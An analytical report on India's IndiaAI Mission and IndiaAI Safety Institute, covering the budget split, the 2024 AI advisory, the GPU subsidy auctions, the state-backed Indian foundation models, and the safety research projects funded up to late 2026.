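# The IndiaAI Mission and the IndiaAI Safety Institute: the domestic programme behind the 2026 AI summit in New Delhi

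## India's AI programme before the summit, March 2024 to February 2025

The IndiaAI Mission is the Indian government's national programme for artificial intelligence (AI). Prime Minister Narendra Modi's Cabinet approved it on 7 March 2024 with a budget of Rs 10,371.92 crore over five years, and the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) runs it. In February 2026, MeitY organised the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi under the Mission. It was the fourth in a series of international AI summits and the first held in the Global South. The host of a summit has considerable influence over its agenda. By the time India took on that role, its government had decided its domestic spending priorities for AI and made a poor first attempt at writing rules.

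Indian budgets use lakh (100,000) and crore (10 million), so the outlay comes to about Rs 104 billion. *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India, puts it at $1.3 billion. The units are easy to convert wrongly. The *Briefer on MeitY's Report on AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from the US-India business group USISPF, gives almost $12 million, which is roughly a hundred times too small.

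### Seven pillars and where the money goes

The IndiaAI Independent Business Division does the Mission's day-to-day work. It is part of Digital India Corporation, a company under MeitY. The Cabinet divided the Mission into seven parts, which the government calls pillars. PMIndia's *Cabinet Approves Ambitious IndiaAI Mission to Strengthen the AI Innovation Ecosystem* is the official notice of the decision.

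The biggest pillar is IndiaAI Compute Capacity, under which the government and private firms are to assemble at least 10,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train and run AI models. Users rent them by the GPU-hour (one chip for one hour) at a subsidised price. The IndiaAI Innovation Centre is to develop Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that can be adapted to many tasks. Startup Financing gives AI start-ups easier access to funds. FutureSkills adds AI courses at universities and sets up data labs in smaller cities. The Application Development Initiative supports AI tools for problems that ministries and state departments have put forward, and the Datasets Platform is to give start-ups and researchers a single place to find non-personal data. Safe & Trusted AI covers home-grown tools for responsible AI, self-assessment checklists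 for innovators, and governance frameworks.

On 4 December 2024 Jitin Prasada, MeitY's junior minister, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, how much of the mission's budget would go to computing (Agrawal, 2024, *Big chunk of India AI Mission fund to go into AI compute*). MeitY's *Progress of IndiaAI Mission* (2024), a written answer of 20 December to the upper house, the Rajya Sabha, gives the full budget split. The last column of the table below shows each figure as a share of the total.

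| Pillar | Rs crore | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Compute Capacity | 4,563.36 | 44.0% |
| Innovation Centre | 1,971.37 | 19.0% |
| Startup Financing | 1,942.50 | 18.7% |
| FutureSkills | 882.94 | 8.5% |
| Application Development Initiative | 689.05 | 6.6% |
| Datasets Platform | 199.55 | 1.9% |
| Safe & Trusted AI | 20.46 | 0.2% |
| Overheads and contingency | 102.69 | 1.0% |
| Total | 10,371.92 | 100% |

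Computing, models and start-up finance together take 82% of the Mission's budget. Safe & Trusted AI takes 0.2%, or about $2.5 million. The Mission's own overheads get five times as much, and computing gets 223 times as much. The comparison with computing exaggerates the neglect, since chips cost far more than checklists, but the sum is also small in absolute terms. Shared among the eight research projects that MeitY had selected by December 2024, it would come to about Rs 2.6 crore each, with nothing left for frameworks or guidelines. The government did not raise the sum when it announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute, a research body under the Mission, on 30 January 2025. An answer in the Rajya Sabha on 7 February 2025 gives the same split.

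The eight projects are academic and fairly narrow. According to MeitY's list, the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) in Jodhpur is working on machine unlearning, which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The National Institute of Technology in Raipur has a project on bias in health-care systems, and Civic Data Labs is building an open-source toolkit for auditing algorithms. The other five deal with synthetic data, explainability, privacy, fairness and the testing of large language models. Judging by their titles, none deals with the catastrophic risks that the first AI summit focused on in 2023.

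The Mission spent little in its first year. MeitY invited companies to apply as suppliers of cloud computing in August 2024 and had received 19 bids when bidding closed on 28 November. The ministry reported only consultations on the Innovation Centre and the start-up fund. It had one model data lab in Delhi, plans for 27 more, and 900 entries to a competition for AI applications in fields such as health care and farming. The government set aside Rs 552 crore for 2024-25 and then cut the estimate to Rs 173 crore, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. The lower figure is under 2% of the five-year total. The next budget gave the Mission Rs 2,000 crore, and nearly all of the spending was still to come when Modi went to Paris in February 2025.

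### The advisory of March 2024

The government was much less sure about rules for AI. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. Around the same time, according to Mohanty and Sahu, MeitY published a blueprint for a Digital India Act that mentioned the "regulation of high-risk AI systems". On 1 March 2024, after almost a year of quiet and six days before the Cabinet approved the Mission, MeitY sent online companies a letter that read like a licensing rule.

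ThePrint's *Govt asks AI platforms to seek approval for deploying under-trial AI* places the government's advisory days after a controversy over an answer Google's AI gave about Modi. Internet Governance Project's *Unpacking India's New AI Advisory* (2024) treats it as part of closer scrutiny of foreign technology companies as a national election approached.

The letter, MeitY's *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024), went to "intermediaries" and "platforms". In Indian law, an intermediary is a company that stores or transmits material for others, such as a web host or a search engine. The Information Technology Act and its 2021 rules already required these companies to act against unlawful content. MeitY extended this duty to AI, requiring companies to make sure that the AI models on their services did not let anyone spread unlawful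 material, and that their systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. If their software could produce deepfakes (convincing fabrications of a real person's face or voice) or other misinformation, they were to attach a permanent label or metadata that could be used to trace the output's origin.

Most of the trouble came from a clause on "under-testing / unreliable" models, which companies could offer to Indian users only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India" and only after labelling the output as possibly wrong. MeitY wanted companies to comply immediately and submit a status report within 15 days, and it reminded them that they could face prosecution.

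Aravind Srinivas, chief executive of the AI company Perplexity, called the advisory a "bad move by India", the legal site IPRMENTLAW reported. Start-ups warned that an approval process could kill their ventures and leave the field to bigger firms that can afford the paperwork, according to *India's Nimble AI Approach* (Nachiappan, 2024), a brief for a research institute in Singapore. MeitY had not defined "platform" or "unreliable", so it was hard to know who had to do what. Every model makes errors, so on a literal reading the clause covered all of them. PSA Legal's *MEITY Advisory on AI Tools and Intermediaries* objects that India had no testing standard, certification scheme or recognised laboratory by which a company could show that its model was reliable.

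PSA Legal thought the advisory arguably exceeded MeitY's legal authority, because nothing in the Act empowers the ministry to license AI. IAPP's *India's foray into regulating AI* also explains that advisories are not binding rules in Indian law. A company that ignored the permission clause might therefore have broken no law. But the same letter contained a threat of prosecution, and a cautious legal department would have had trouble separating the clause from that threat.

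The government first tried to narrow the demand. According to iTnews Asia's *India drops plan to require approval for AI model launches*, it announced that start-ups would not need permission. Nachiappan thinks such statements caused confusion, since it was unclear whether the advisory applied to every platform or only to those able to bear the burden of complying. On 15 March MeitY withdrew the advisory and issued another.

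The revised advisory retreated from licensing but left a fair amount of pressure on companies over what their models put out. A clause-by-clause comparison by the law firm Lakshmikumaran & Sridharan found that it dropped the permission requirement and the status report. Companies still had to tell users that an under-tested model might be unreliable. The revision also kept the duties on unlawful content, bias and elections, and it expanded the metadata requirement to show who had altered a piece of content. MeitY sent this version to eight large social media companies "for now", according to Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024). It was still in force when Mohanty and Sahu published in November 2024.

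Nachiappan takes the episode as proof of a nimble government. Mohanty and Sahu, who interviewed seventeen officials, executives, lawyers and scholars, instead describe disagreement within the government. MeitY favoured light regulation, while other parts of the government wanted more. One official suggested that the March advisory resulted from another agency's influence. This claim rests on a single anonymous source and deflects responsibility from MeitY, which issued the advisory. But it would explain why the ministry demanded permits for AI one week and got a Rs 10,000 crore programme to promote AI through Cabinet the next.

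### A regulatory framework becomes draft guidelines

After March 2024 the government leaned towards what officials call light-touch regulation, which relies on existing laws and voluntary guidelines instead of a dedicated AI law. None of the industry representatives whom Mohanty and Sahu spoke to wanted a standalone law, and most of the activists, academics and lawyers agreed that India should not pass a comprehensive one yet. But some activists distrusted the industry's lobbying for self-regulation, academics thought existing laws were ill-equipped for the new risks, and one activist wanted immediate intervention in the government's own use of AI.

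The government had already set up an advisory group in November 2023 to develop an "AI for India-Specific Regulatory Framework". The group worked under the Principal Scientific Advisor, who advises the prime minister on science. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the department of data science and AI at IIT Madras, led the subcommittee that drafted the document. When MeitY released it for comment in January 2025, it had become a report on the development of AI governance guidelines.

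The subcommittee reviewed Indian law for gaps. It thought that the Information Technology Act, the penal code and the law protecting children from sexual offences might well be enough to deal with deepfakes, with help from technical measures such as watermarking, and it preferred applying these laws to writing new ones. It was more worried about copyright, because a developer who trains a model on protected works without permission may produce infringing output. According to USISPF's summary, the subcommittee raised the idea of guardrails for rights holders.

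Its main proposals were for new bodies within the government. It proposed a permanent committee to coordinate AI policy across ministries and regulators, which Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report* describes as the centre of the plan. A technical secretariat of MeitY officials, outside hires and consultants would supply the expertise that the ministry lacked. The secretariat would also keep a database of AI incidents and encourage companies to report failures without fear of punishment.

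Sridhar (2025), in *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report*, thought that some of the subcommittee's recommendations might go beyond light-touch regulation if the government acted on them. The subcommittee had made minimising harm the core aim of regulation. It had considered licensing companies, but judged it better to start by regulating AI according to the sector in which it is used. It also suggested a "techno-legal" approach, in which technology helps to implement the law, for instance through audit trails that show which company in a supply chain is responsible for a fault. Sridhar complained that it was unclear which legal instrument would put these recommendations into effect, and that the repeated preference for voluntary commitments could weaken the rest. The draft also contained almost nothing on the use of personal data to train models.

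USISPF found the same document practical and light, which seems the better reading of the proposals themselves. The committee, the secretariat and the database would all give the government more information without binding companies to anything.

MeitY first gave the public until 27 January to comment, then extended the deadline. The consultation closed on 27 February, according to IndiaAI. The final guidelines came out in November 2025.

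### Paris and the choice of the next host

The summit series began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where the British government gathered representatives of 29 governments and a handful of AI companies to discuss the catastrophic risks of AI. The second summit was held in Seoul in 2024. The third, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, drew more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, and its French hosts shifted the focus to innovation and economic opportunity. Many safety experts were disappointed, and Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity". Fifty-eight countries, including India, signed the closing statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused.

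Modi chaired the Paris summit jointly with President Emmanuel Macron. India had already held the G20 presidency in 2023, when the New Delhi leaders' declaration committed members to a "pro-innovation" approach to governing AI. In 2024 it was also lead chair of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an intergovernmental body, and it hosted two of the body's meetings, in December 2023 and July 2024. MeitY's *IndiaAI Mission* (2024) puts attendance at more than 22,000 for the first and more than 12,000 for the second, which makes both far larger than the Paris summit.

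In Paris, Modi spoke of the need to "democratise technology" and secure access for all, especially in the Global South. Eleven months earlier, the Cabinet had promised in its notice on the Mission to democratise computing power. The shared word is weak evidence by itself of a link between the speech and the Mission, because MeitY almost routinely uses it to open its answers to Parliament on AI. After the speech, the French presidency announced that India would host the next summit.

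## Subsidised computing and government-backed models, from January 2025

On 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before the Paris summit, MeitY's minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced the first prices for the Mission's computing and invited developers to propose Indian foundation models. By late 2026 the Mission's funding had produced several Indian models, and the Mission's suppliers had more chips than Indian users wanted to rent.

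### How the computing subsidy works

Private data-centre and cloud companies own the chips, and MeitY sets their prices by auction. MeitY's *Union Minister of Electronics & IT, Railways and I&B announces major initiatives* (2025) describes the rules. Each company quotes an hourly price for each type of chip it can supply. The lowest quote becomes the price for that type, and other bidders can supply it only if they match that price. Ten of the 19 companies that had applied by November 2024 passed the technical review, including Jio Platforms, Tata Communications and the data-centre company Yotta. Approved companies list their chips on an online portal, where start-ups, small businesses, academics and public bodies apply for GPU-hours. The Mission pays up to 40% of an approved user's bill.

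The average winning bid was Rs 115.85 per GPU-hour. According to Outlook Business' *AI Compute In India To Cost Less Than Half Of Global Rates*, Vaishnaw compared this with a global rate of $2.50 to $3, or up to about Rs 259. The comparison makes the scheme look slightly better than it is, since the average includes small, cheap chips as well as the powerful ones developers use for training. For high-end chips, Vaishnaw gave a price of about Rs 150, which the subsidy cuts to Rs 90, and that is still cheap. MeitY's official table of discounts is harder to trust, because it puts the market price of an Nvidia H100, a widely used training chip, at Rs 480 an hour, almost twice the top of Vaishnaw's own global range.

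The full 40% subsidy is worth about Rs 13.7 crore over 30 days to a user running 4,096 GPUs, the number MeitY later allotted to the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam AI. That use comes to 2.95 million GPU-hours (4,096 × 24 × 30), which cost about Rs 34.2 crore at the average bid. The Mission pays the subsidy and the user pays the remaining Rs 20.5 crore.

The actual cost depends heavily on the type of chip. The table below shows the cost of the same 4,096 chips for 30 days, using the lowest one-month bids in the second auction as reported in MeitY's *India's Common Compute Capacity Crosses 34,000 GPUs* (2025).

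| Nvidia chip | Lowest bid (Rs per GPU-hour) | Full bill (Rs crore) | User's share after 40% subsidy (Rs crore) |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4 | 29.00 | 8.6 | 5.1 |
| A100 (80 GB) | 89.10 | 26.3 | 15.8 |
| H100 SXM | 134.10 | 39.5 | 23.7 |
| B200 | 308.00 | 90.8 | 54.5 |

The B200, the newest of the four, costs more than ten times as much as the L4. Even after the subsidy, it costs about Rs 185 an hour at this bid. PIB's *India AI Stack* (2026), a paper from the government's press office, gives rates of under Rs 100 for the whole portal, which is too low for the B200.

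### Onboarded chips and installed chips

The Cabinet had asked for at least 10,000 GPUs. Bidders in the first auction offered 18,693, though MeitY later put the figure at 18,417. The second auction added 15,916, which took the total to 34,333 in May 2025. By February 2026, after a third round, PIB counted 38,000 GPUs and 1,050 TPUs, Google's equivalent chips. At the summit that month, the government announced another 20,000 GPUs.

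These are onboarded GPUs, meaning chips that approved companies have committed to the portal but may not yet have installed. In June 2025 just over 17,300 of the 34,333 were in place, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt's IndiaAI Mission*. Jio Platforms and CtrlS, two of the ten companies from the first auction, had installed none, and pointed out that their contracts gave them until 7 August. When MeitY was about to name its second group of model builders, Outlook Business' *Govt to Extend IndiaAI Incentives to 8 Homegrown Foundational-Model Teams* still put the installed total at 17,374 and reported warnings of a "supply crunch". The headline number in 2025 was therefore about twice the number available to use. PIB's count for February 2026 does not separate installed chips from committed ones.

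The government is also acquiring its own computing capacity. PIB describes plans for a secure cluster of 3,000 GPUs for strategic uses, and by August 2026 the government had ordered a separate high-performance system for a state data centre in Delhi.

### Choosing the model builders

MeitY issued its call for models ten days after the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek had built a leading model for far less than its international competitors spent, which inspired several Indian AI leaders, according to *India Pushes to Build Indigenous AI*. R1 may have affected the timing or tone of the call, but the Cabinet had set aside money for Indian models ten months earlier.

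In Millennium Post's *Govt invested in indigenous AI models to tackle bias*, S. Krishnan, MeitY's most senior civil servant, gave two reasons for spending public money on Indian models. They would learn mainly from Indian data, which should reduce bias, and no foreigner would hold the "kill switch". The call therefore required developers to train on Indian datasets. MeitY also judged each team's record, technical approach, budget and plans for public use.

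MeitY received 67 proposals in the first batch and had 506 by the end of April 2025. Sachdeva, in *From Proposals to Products*, a review for the policy institute IMPRI, notes that 43 of them were for large language models needing at least 2,000 GPUs each. Running those 43 projects at once would have taken at least 86,000 GPUs, so MeitY could support only a few large projects, whatever their quality.

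It chose Sarvam first, on 26 April, to build an open-source model with 120 billion parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. Three more firms followed on 30 May. Soket AI proposed another 120-billion-parameter model, for uses including defence and health care. Gnani AI was to build a 14-billion-parameter voice model, and Gan AI a 70-billion-parameter text-to-speech model. In September 2025 MeitY added eight more developers, including the IT company Tech Mahindra and BharatGen, a consortium led by IIT Bombay. There were twelve developers by the time of the summit and twenty by August 2026, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026), which covers a government reply in the Lok Sabha. The developers keep the intellectual property.

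Support varies widely between the developers. Sachdeva puts BharatGen's at Rs 900 crore to Rs 988.6 crore, by far the most of any developer. That is almost half the five-year budget of the Innovation Centre, the Mission's pillar for models. Some of the others received as little as Rs 2.61 crore.

### How much the state pays

Published accounts differ on how much of model builders' computing costs the state covers. Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups*, relaying a Moneycontrol report that cites an unnamed source, reports that the state pays for all of a foundation model's computing and that the 40% limit applies only to other uses. PIB's paper of February 2026 instead puts the support at "up to 25% of compute costs", through a mix of grants and equity.

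Sarvam's figures fit neither account. Its project cost was Rs 246.71 crore and its subsidy was Rs 98.68 crore, or 40%. These figures appear in the same article that reports the 100% subsidy. The project cost also matches the price of computing alone, since 4,096 H100s for six months, at the winning six-month bid of Rs 139 per GPU-hour, come to about Rs 246 crore. So other costs, such as salaries or data, do not explain the low percentage.

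The state could still have financed the other 60% in return for shares. After critics asked why a taxpayer-supported model was not open source, Sarvam co-founder Pratyush Kumar described the arrangement as compute for equity, according to Outlook Business' *Sarvam AI to Open‑Source IndiaAI Mission's Foundational LLMs*. Sarvam gave the government debentures that must later convert into shares. Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* puts the expected stake at 1-2% of a company valued at $1.5 billion. That would be worth $15 million to $30 million, compared with a subsidy of about $11 million at the 2025 exchange rate. The gap might mean that the state financed more than 40%, or only that the debentures convert on terms that favour the state. The Free Press Journal article gives the state's share of GPU costs as up to 40%.

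The 25% may refer to separate funding. Sachdeva mentions an allocation, on top of computing, for costs such as datasets and staff, and PIB's wording could be a garbled description of it. For Sarvam's computing, 40% is the best-supported figure, and the claim of 100% comes from one anonymous source. "Subsidy" is also an imprecise word for support that the company repays in shares.

### The models launched at the summit

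In January 2025, Vaishnaw expected at least six developers to build foundation models within eight to ten months. Three of the developers the Mission supports launched models at the summit, more than a year later. Sarvam released 30B and 105B, which have about 30 billion and 105 billion parameters; the original plan was for a model with 120 billion. BharatGen launched Param2, a 17-billion-parameter model that handles 22 Indian languages, and Gnani launched a set of voice tools called Vachana.

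Sarvam reported that its 105B model scored 90.6 on the general knowledge test MMLU, 98.6 on the mathematics test Math500 and 71.7 on the coding test LiveCodeBench v6. On some tests it matched or beat open models of similar size, including OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B. Evaluators preferred Sarvam's answers to competitors' about 90% of the time on Indian-language text, a result that matters more for the Mission's purpose.

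But Sarvam supplied these results itself, and Sachdeva cites no outside test of any of the new models. High scores on MMLU and Math500 also meant little by 2026, because many models did well on both. Krishnan told NDTV that BharatGen's results were "comparable with the best in the business", but he too relied on benchmarks that the developers had published. A 17-billion-parameter model that matched the world's best systems would be astonishing, so the claim needs an independent test.

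Sachdeva also found little evidence by early 2026 that government departments or companies were using the models on a large scale. By August the government's list of launches included a video-generation model from Avataar AI.

### Capacity without enough users

The government told the Lok Sabha in August 2026 that it had sanctioned 93.18 lakh (9.3 million) GPU-hours for 237 projects. That is 2.8% of the 333 million GPU-hours that 38,000 GPUs would supply if they ran continuously for a year. The average was about 39,000 hours per project, enough to keep four or five GPUs busy for a year.

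This total cannot include all the computing for model builders, because Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs for six months amount to about 177 lakh hours, nearly twice the figure for all 237 projects. Adding Sarvam raises the share to 8%. Outlook Business expected the other three firms in the first group to receive similar allotments, and if they did, the share would be about 24%. Comparing allotments from more than one year with a single year's supply inflates that estimate, but it also leaves out BharatGen and the later developers, so actual use could be higher.

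The subsidy money was even more concentrated. By mid-2025 the Mission had paid out about Rs 111.85 crore for GPU access, and Sarvam's Rs 98.68 crore would account for 88% of it, although ministers describe the scheme as democratising computing.

In October 2026 a senior official admitted that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now". According to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026), the government was likely to encourage the Mission's suppliers to sell computing to customers worldwide at commercial rates. The suppliers had asked for this so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. They would charge foreign customers more than the auction price.

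The government has changed the terms for its next 10,000 GPUs. Until now, a supplier lost money if nobody rented its chips. Under the new terms, the government will buy five years' worth of GPU time and allocate it to applicants, so the taxpayer takes on that risk. Ten thousand GPUs running for five years provide 438 million GPU-hours. At the average bid of about Rs 115 an hour, these would cost about Rs 5,000 crore, more than the Rs 4,563 crore that the Cabinet gave the entire computing pillar. The government would have to buy only part of the time, choose mostly cheaper chips or find more money. A five-year purchase starting in late 2026 would also run well past the end of the Mission in 2029.

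### Computing or data

Some critics think the Mission is buying the wrong thing. Sahdev (2026), in *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half*, argues that computing gets cheaper every year without India's help and that a GPU bought today will be obsolete within a few years, so the government could buy better chips later. Sahdev adds that good data in Indian languages is becoming scarcer, because machine-written text is filling the web and privacy rules are making human material more expensive to collect. Elderly speakers of small languages are also dying, and a language cannot be recorded after its last fluent speakers have died.

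Sahdev would keep the computing subsidy and spend any additional money on data. That would mean paying people to record their languages, scanning court records and radio archives, and settling who owns the data that public services generate. The Mission already has a data platform, AIKosh, which has under 2% of the budget. It grew from 367 datasets in May 2025 to 5,722 by December. This growth only partly addresses Sahdev's concern, because pooling existing datasets does little for languages that nobody has recorded.

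Officials see the Mission as a catalyst. Krishnan put computing first among its three core components, ahead of models, in an interview with Choudhury and Tripathi (*MeitY Secretary S Krishnan*). Chip rental prices are a better reply to Sahdev, since they have not been falling in 2026. Jensen Huang, then the head of Nvidia, told investors in February that even the company's six-year-old GPUs were fully in use in the cloud and that "the pricing is going up". Huang had a commercial interest in saying so, but Business Standard's *From Reliance to Sarvam, Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI* (2026) also reports that Indian founders are struggling to get GPUs, and that some would delay profits to secure them.

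Oddly, founders cannot find GPUs even though the Mission's suppliers do not have enough users. Founders may want newer chips, since 12,896 of the 18,693 GPUs in the first auction were H100s, which Nvidia launched in 2022. Suppliers may also prefer customers who pay commercial rates. There is little evidence yet for either explanation. Sahdev looks wrong about the short-run price of computing, but weak uptake supports the rest of the argument, because another 10,000 GPUs are hard to justify while Indian users leave so much of the existing capacity unused.

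### Sarvam and the Chinese models

In November 2026 Sarvam, the Mission's best-known beneficiary, launched Token Factory, a service that lets customers run Sarvam's own model or open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.AI. That same week Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, warned against dependence on foreign models, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Critics online asked what had become of the company's mission.

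The founders replied that investors had paid for all the chips behind Token Factory and that the revenue would help to fund expensive work on Indian models. They also argued that customers' data would stay in India. There is demand for the service. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports that Sarvam was already processing over 450 billion tokens, or fragments of text, a day on one DeepSeek model. Amar Ujala's *सर्वम एआई पर चीनी मॉडल का विवाद* (2026) reports that the government sided with Sarvam, saying that its support had been for building Indian models, that the commercial service was separate, and that there had been no misuse. However, the government is not neutral, because its debentures give it a small financial interest in Sarvam's success.

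Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where Is Its AI Industry?*, accept that a company with public support must answer for the technology it promised, but they put more of the blame on a policy that picks champions without building an industry around them. That seems fair, since Sarvam did release the models the Mission supported, and it is hard to see why that support should bar it from running a profitable business on its own chips.

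The episode is more awkward for the government's case for Indian models, because a Chinese model running on servers in India sends no data abroad and its developer cannot switch it off. Token Factory therefore largely addresses Krishnan's worry about a kill switch, at a fraction of the cost of training a new model. It does nothing about bias or the poor coverage of Indian languages, which are now the stronger reasons to pay for Indian models. Independence in hardware is further away. The developers the Mission supports train on imported chips, and Nvidia became an investor in Sarvam in August 2026.

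## The IndiaAI Safety Institute, from its announcement to late 2026

Minister Vaishnaw announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute on 30 January 2025, along with the first GPU prices. The Institute belongs to the Mission's Safe & Trusted AI pillar, which gets 0.2% of the budget, and its job is to research the risks of AI under Indian conditions. By October 2026 the Mission was funding 13 safety projects, but a senior official still spoke of the Institute as yet to be formally constituted.

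### The debate in 2024

An AI safety institute is usually a public body that tests AI models for risks and advises the government about them. Britain founded the first around the time of the Bletchley summit, and the United States, Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon had their own. In *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, an essay for Carnegie India, Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) urged the government to start discussing an Indian one. They thought it could contribute expertise to the safety tools the Mission already planned to fund. They also expected companies to support it, because a country that could test AI well might have less need for burdensome rules.

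In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes*, another Carnegie India essay, Chaudhuri (2024) found that supporters of an Indian institute hoped it would supply technical skills that the government lacked and stop rich countries from writing the global norms alone. Sceptics in industry and government feared one more regulator in a field already crowded with ministries, and some suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

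People feared a regulator partly because they misunderstood the foreign institutes. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had pointed out three months earlier that Britain's institute has no regulatory powers. Among their examples, only the EU's AI Office has such powers, and it can enforce the EU's AI Act.

Chaudhuri wanted India to ignore the foreign models and instead set up a physical centre, perhaps at a leading technology university, linked to groups already working on AI around the country. It would offer cheap computing and laboratories for uses such as farming, water and health, and would welcome technologists from countries like Kenya and Nauru. Regulation would stay with the ministries. The plan is attractive for a research hub, but it includes little that would help a government judge whether a particular AI model was dangerous.

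In October 2024, MeitY began consulting on the institute's objectives, structure and partners, and on how it could develop safety tools suited to India. Abhishek Singh, then the Mission's chief executive, chaired a meeting on 7 October. Officials told attendees that the institute would help set standards and guidelines without acting as a regulator, according to Odisha Bytes, citing a Hindustan Times report based on six people who knew of the plans.

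Some replies asked for much more. *Inputs for the Discussion towards AI Safety Institute's Stakeholder Consultation* (2024), from the New Delhi non-profit Digital Empowerment Foundation, proposed giving civil society at least 20% of the seats. It also proposed that a safety committee with one outside member clear each AI tool before deployment. That would have revived prior approval for AI about seven months after MeitY dropped the permission clause from its March advisory.

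The narrower view of the institute's role prevailed. Ikigai Law's *India's AI Safety Institute* (2025) describes a roundtable of more than 20 people from industry, government, embassies, universities and civil society. They agreed that the institute should advise and build skills but have no enforcement powers. Several favoured a small coordinating centre with regional partners.

In December 2024 Derek O'Brien, an opposition member of the Rajya Sabha, asked whether the institute would advise rather than regulate, and whether there was a procedure for choosing its members. MeitY's written reply, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024), answers neither question. It mentions the consultation and covers India's place in international AI rankings, the bidding for GPUs and the location of 27 planned data labs.

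### Hub, spokes and cells

The announcement came eleven days before the Paris summit opened. Mohanty and Bharadwaj had written that an institute would help India stay involved in conversations such as the summit, and India may have chosen the date because it wanted to arrive with one. According to IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), the Mission would "incubate" the Institute, which would base its research on Indian datasets and take account of the country's social and linguistic diversity.

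The Institute follows a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small central office assigns most of the work to partner institutions. IndiaAI published the details on 9 May 2025 in a call for partners. Almost any Indian organisation with technical expertise in AI and suitable infrastructure could apply, including universities, research institutes, companies, start-ups, trusts and government agencies. Each could submit one proposal, and the Mission encouraged joint bids.

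Applicants list the areas in which they could help, and each successful applicant sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" on its own premises. The hub divides the work among the cells according to their expertise and can change a cell's tasks as new problems appear. A university with a good speech laboratory, for example, might start with cloned voices and later move on to the safety of voice assistants. The Mission's grant rules apply to the partners.

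The Institute's mandate has four parts:

- research and development on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems that reduce the risks of AI
- frameworks, guidelines and voluntary commitments for governing AI in India
- training and awareness programmes
- preparing India for "next-generation AI systems"

The last of the mandate's four parts comes closest to covering the catastrophic risks discussed at Bletchley, but it is very vague. None of the four parts entitles the Institute to examine a company's model before release.

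The design lets the Institute use AI researchers already spread over dozens of Indian campuses without persuading them to move to Delhi or leave their jobs. Sahiba (2024), in *India's AI Safety Institute*, had supported hub and spoke because the spokes could represent start-ups, civil society and public bodies as well as universities. But Sahiba also wanted the Institute to be well funded and to employ leading researchers. The hub needs such people even if the cells do most of the work, because someone has to decide which risks matter and judge the cells' results. Independence could also be a problem, because AI companies were eligible and one could end up designing the tests for its own kind of product unless the hub prevented it.

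The Mission set a deadline of 9 June 2025 for applications and later extended it to 9 July. It does not appear to have announced the chosen partners since then, or to have named a director, staff or separate budget for the Institute. The website of the Centre for Responsible AI at IIT Madras has a section headed "AISI (AI Safety Institute)", which suggests that the centre has a role but does not prove it. The contact address in the call for partners seems to belong to a fellow working on the Global Partnership on AI, so the hub probably had few staff of its own in mid-2025.

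### Thirteen projects

The Mission's safety research began before the Institute. The first eight projects date from October 2024, and CDO Magazine reports that the Mission chose them from over 2,000 proposals. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the government's standards body for telecoms, is a partner in three of the eight projects. This may help their tools for privacy, fairness and language model testing become part of official standards.

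The Mission invited a second round of proposals on 10 December 2024 and announced the results almost ten months later. The Press Information Bureau's *IndiaAI Scales Up Safe AI Efforts with Cutting-Edge Solutions for Deepfake Detection* (2025) lists five winners from more than 400 proposals.

| Project | Developers | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Saakshya | IIT Jodhpur and IIT Madras | Detecting deepfakes and supporting rules on them |
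| AI Vishleshak | IIT Mandi and Himachal Pradesh's forensic services | Detecting audio and video deepfakes and forged signatures |
| Real-time voice detection | IIT Kharagpur | Detecting cloned voices as they speak |
| Gender bias in agricultural models | Digital Futures Lab and Karya | Public benchmarks for bias in AI that advises farmers |
| Anvil | Globals ITES and IIIT Dharwad | Security testing of language models and other generative AI |

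Three of the five projects detect fakes, which MeitY had also addressed in its March 2024 advisory. The round had also invited work on watermarking, ethical frameworks and risk assessment, but no projects on those topics were selected. The bias project is the most distinctively Indian. A woman who farms may get worse advice from a chatbot that responds as if farmers were men, and foreign developers have little reason to check for this.

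Like the first eight, the new projects do not seem to test frontier models, the most capable systems available, for dangerous capabilities. Anvil, a tool for penetration testing, comes closest. Penetration testing means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. It can show that an outsider could trick a chatbot into revealing private data, but not whether the same model could break into a bank by itself or help someone make a biological weapon.

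The Mission still had 13 safety projects in October 2026, having added none in a year. Splitting the pillar's original budget among 13 projects instead of eight would cut the average from Rs 2.6 crore to about Rs 1.6 crore per project.

### An institute without a formal constitution

Official descriptions differ on whether the Institute exists. According to the May 2025 call for partners, it "has been established". In March 2026 the government's magazine, New India Samachar (2026), reported that it "is working" to build safety and trust in AI.

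The magazine is poor evidence, because the same page counts only eight safety projects and describes others, on subjects such as deepfake detection, as still under evaluation, although MeitY had announced the winners of that round five months earlier. The writer probably copied an old government text.

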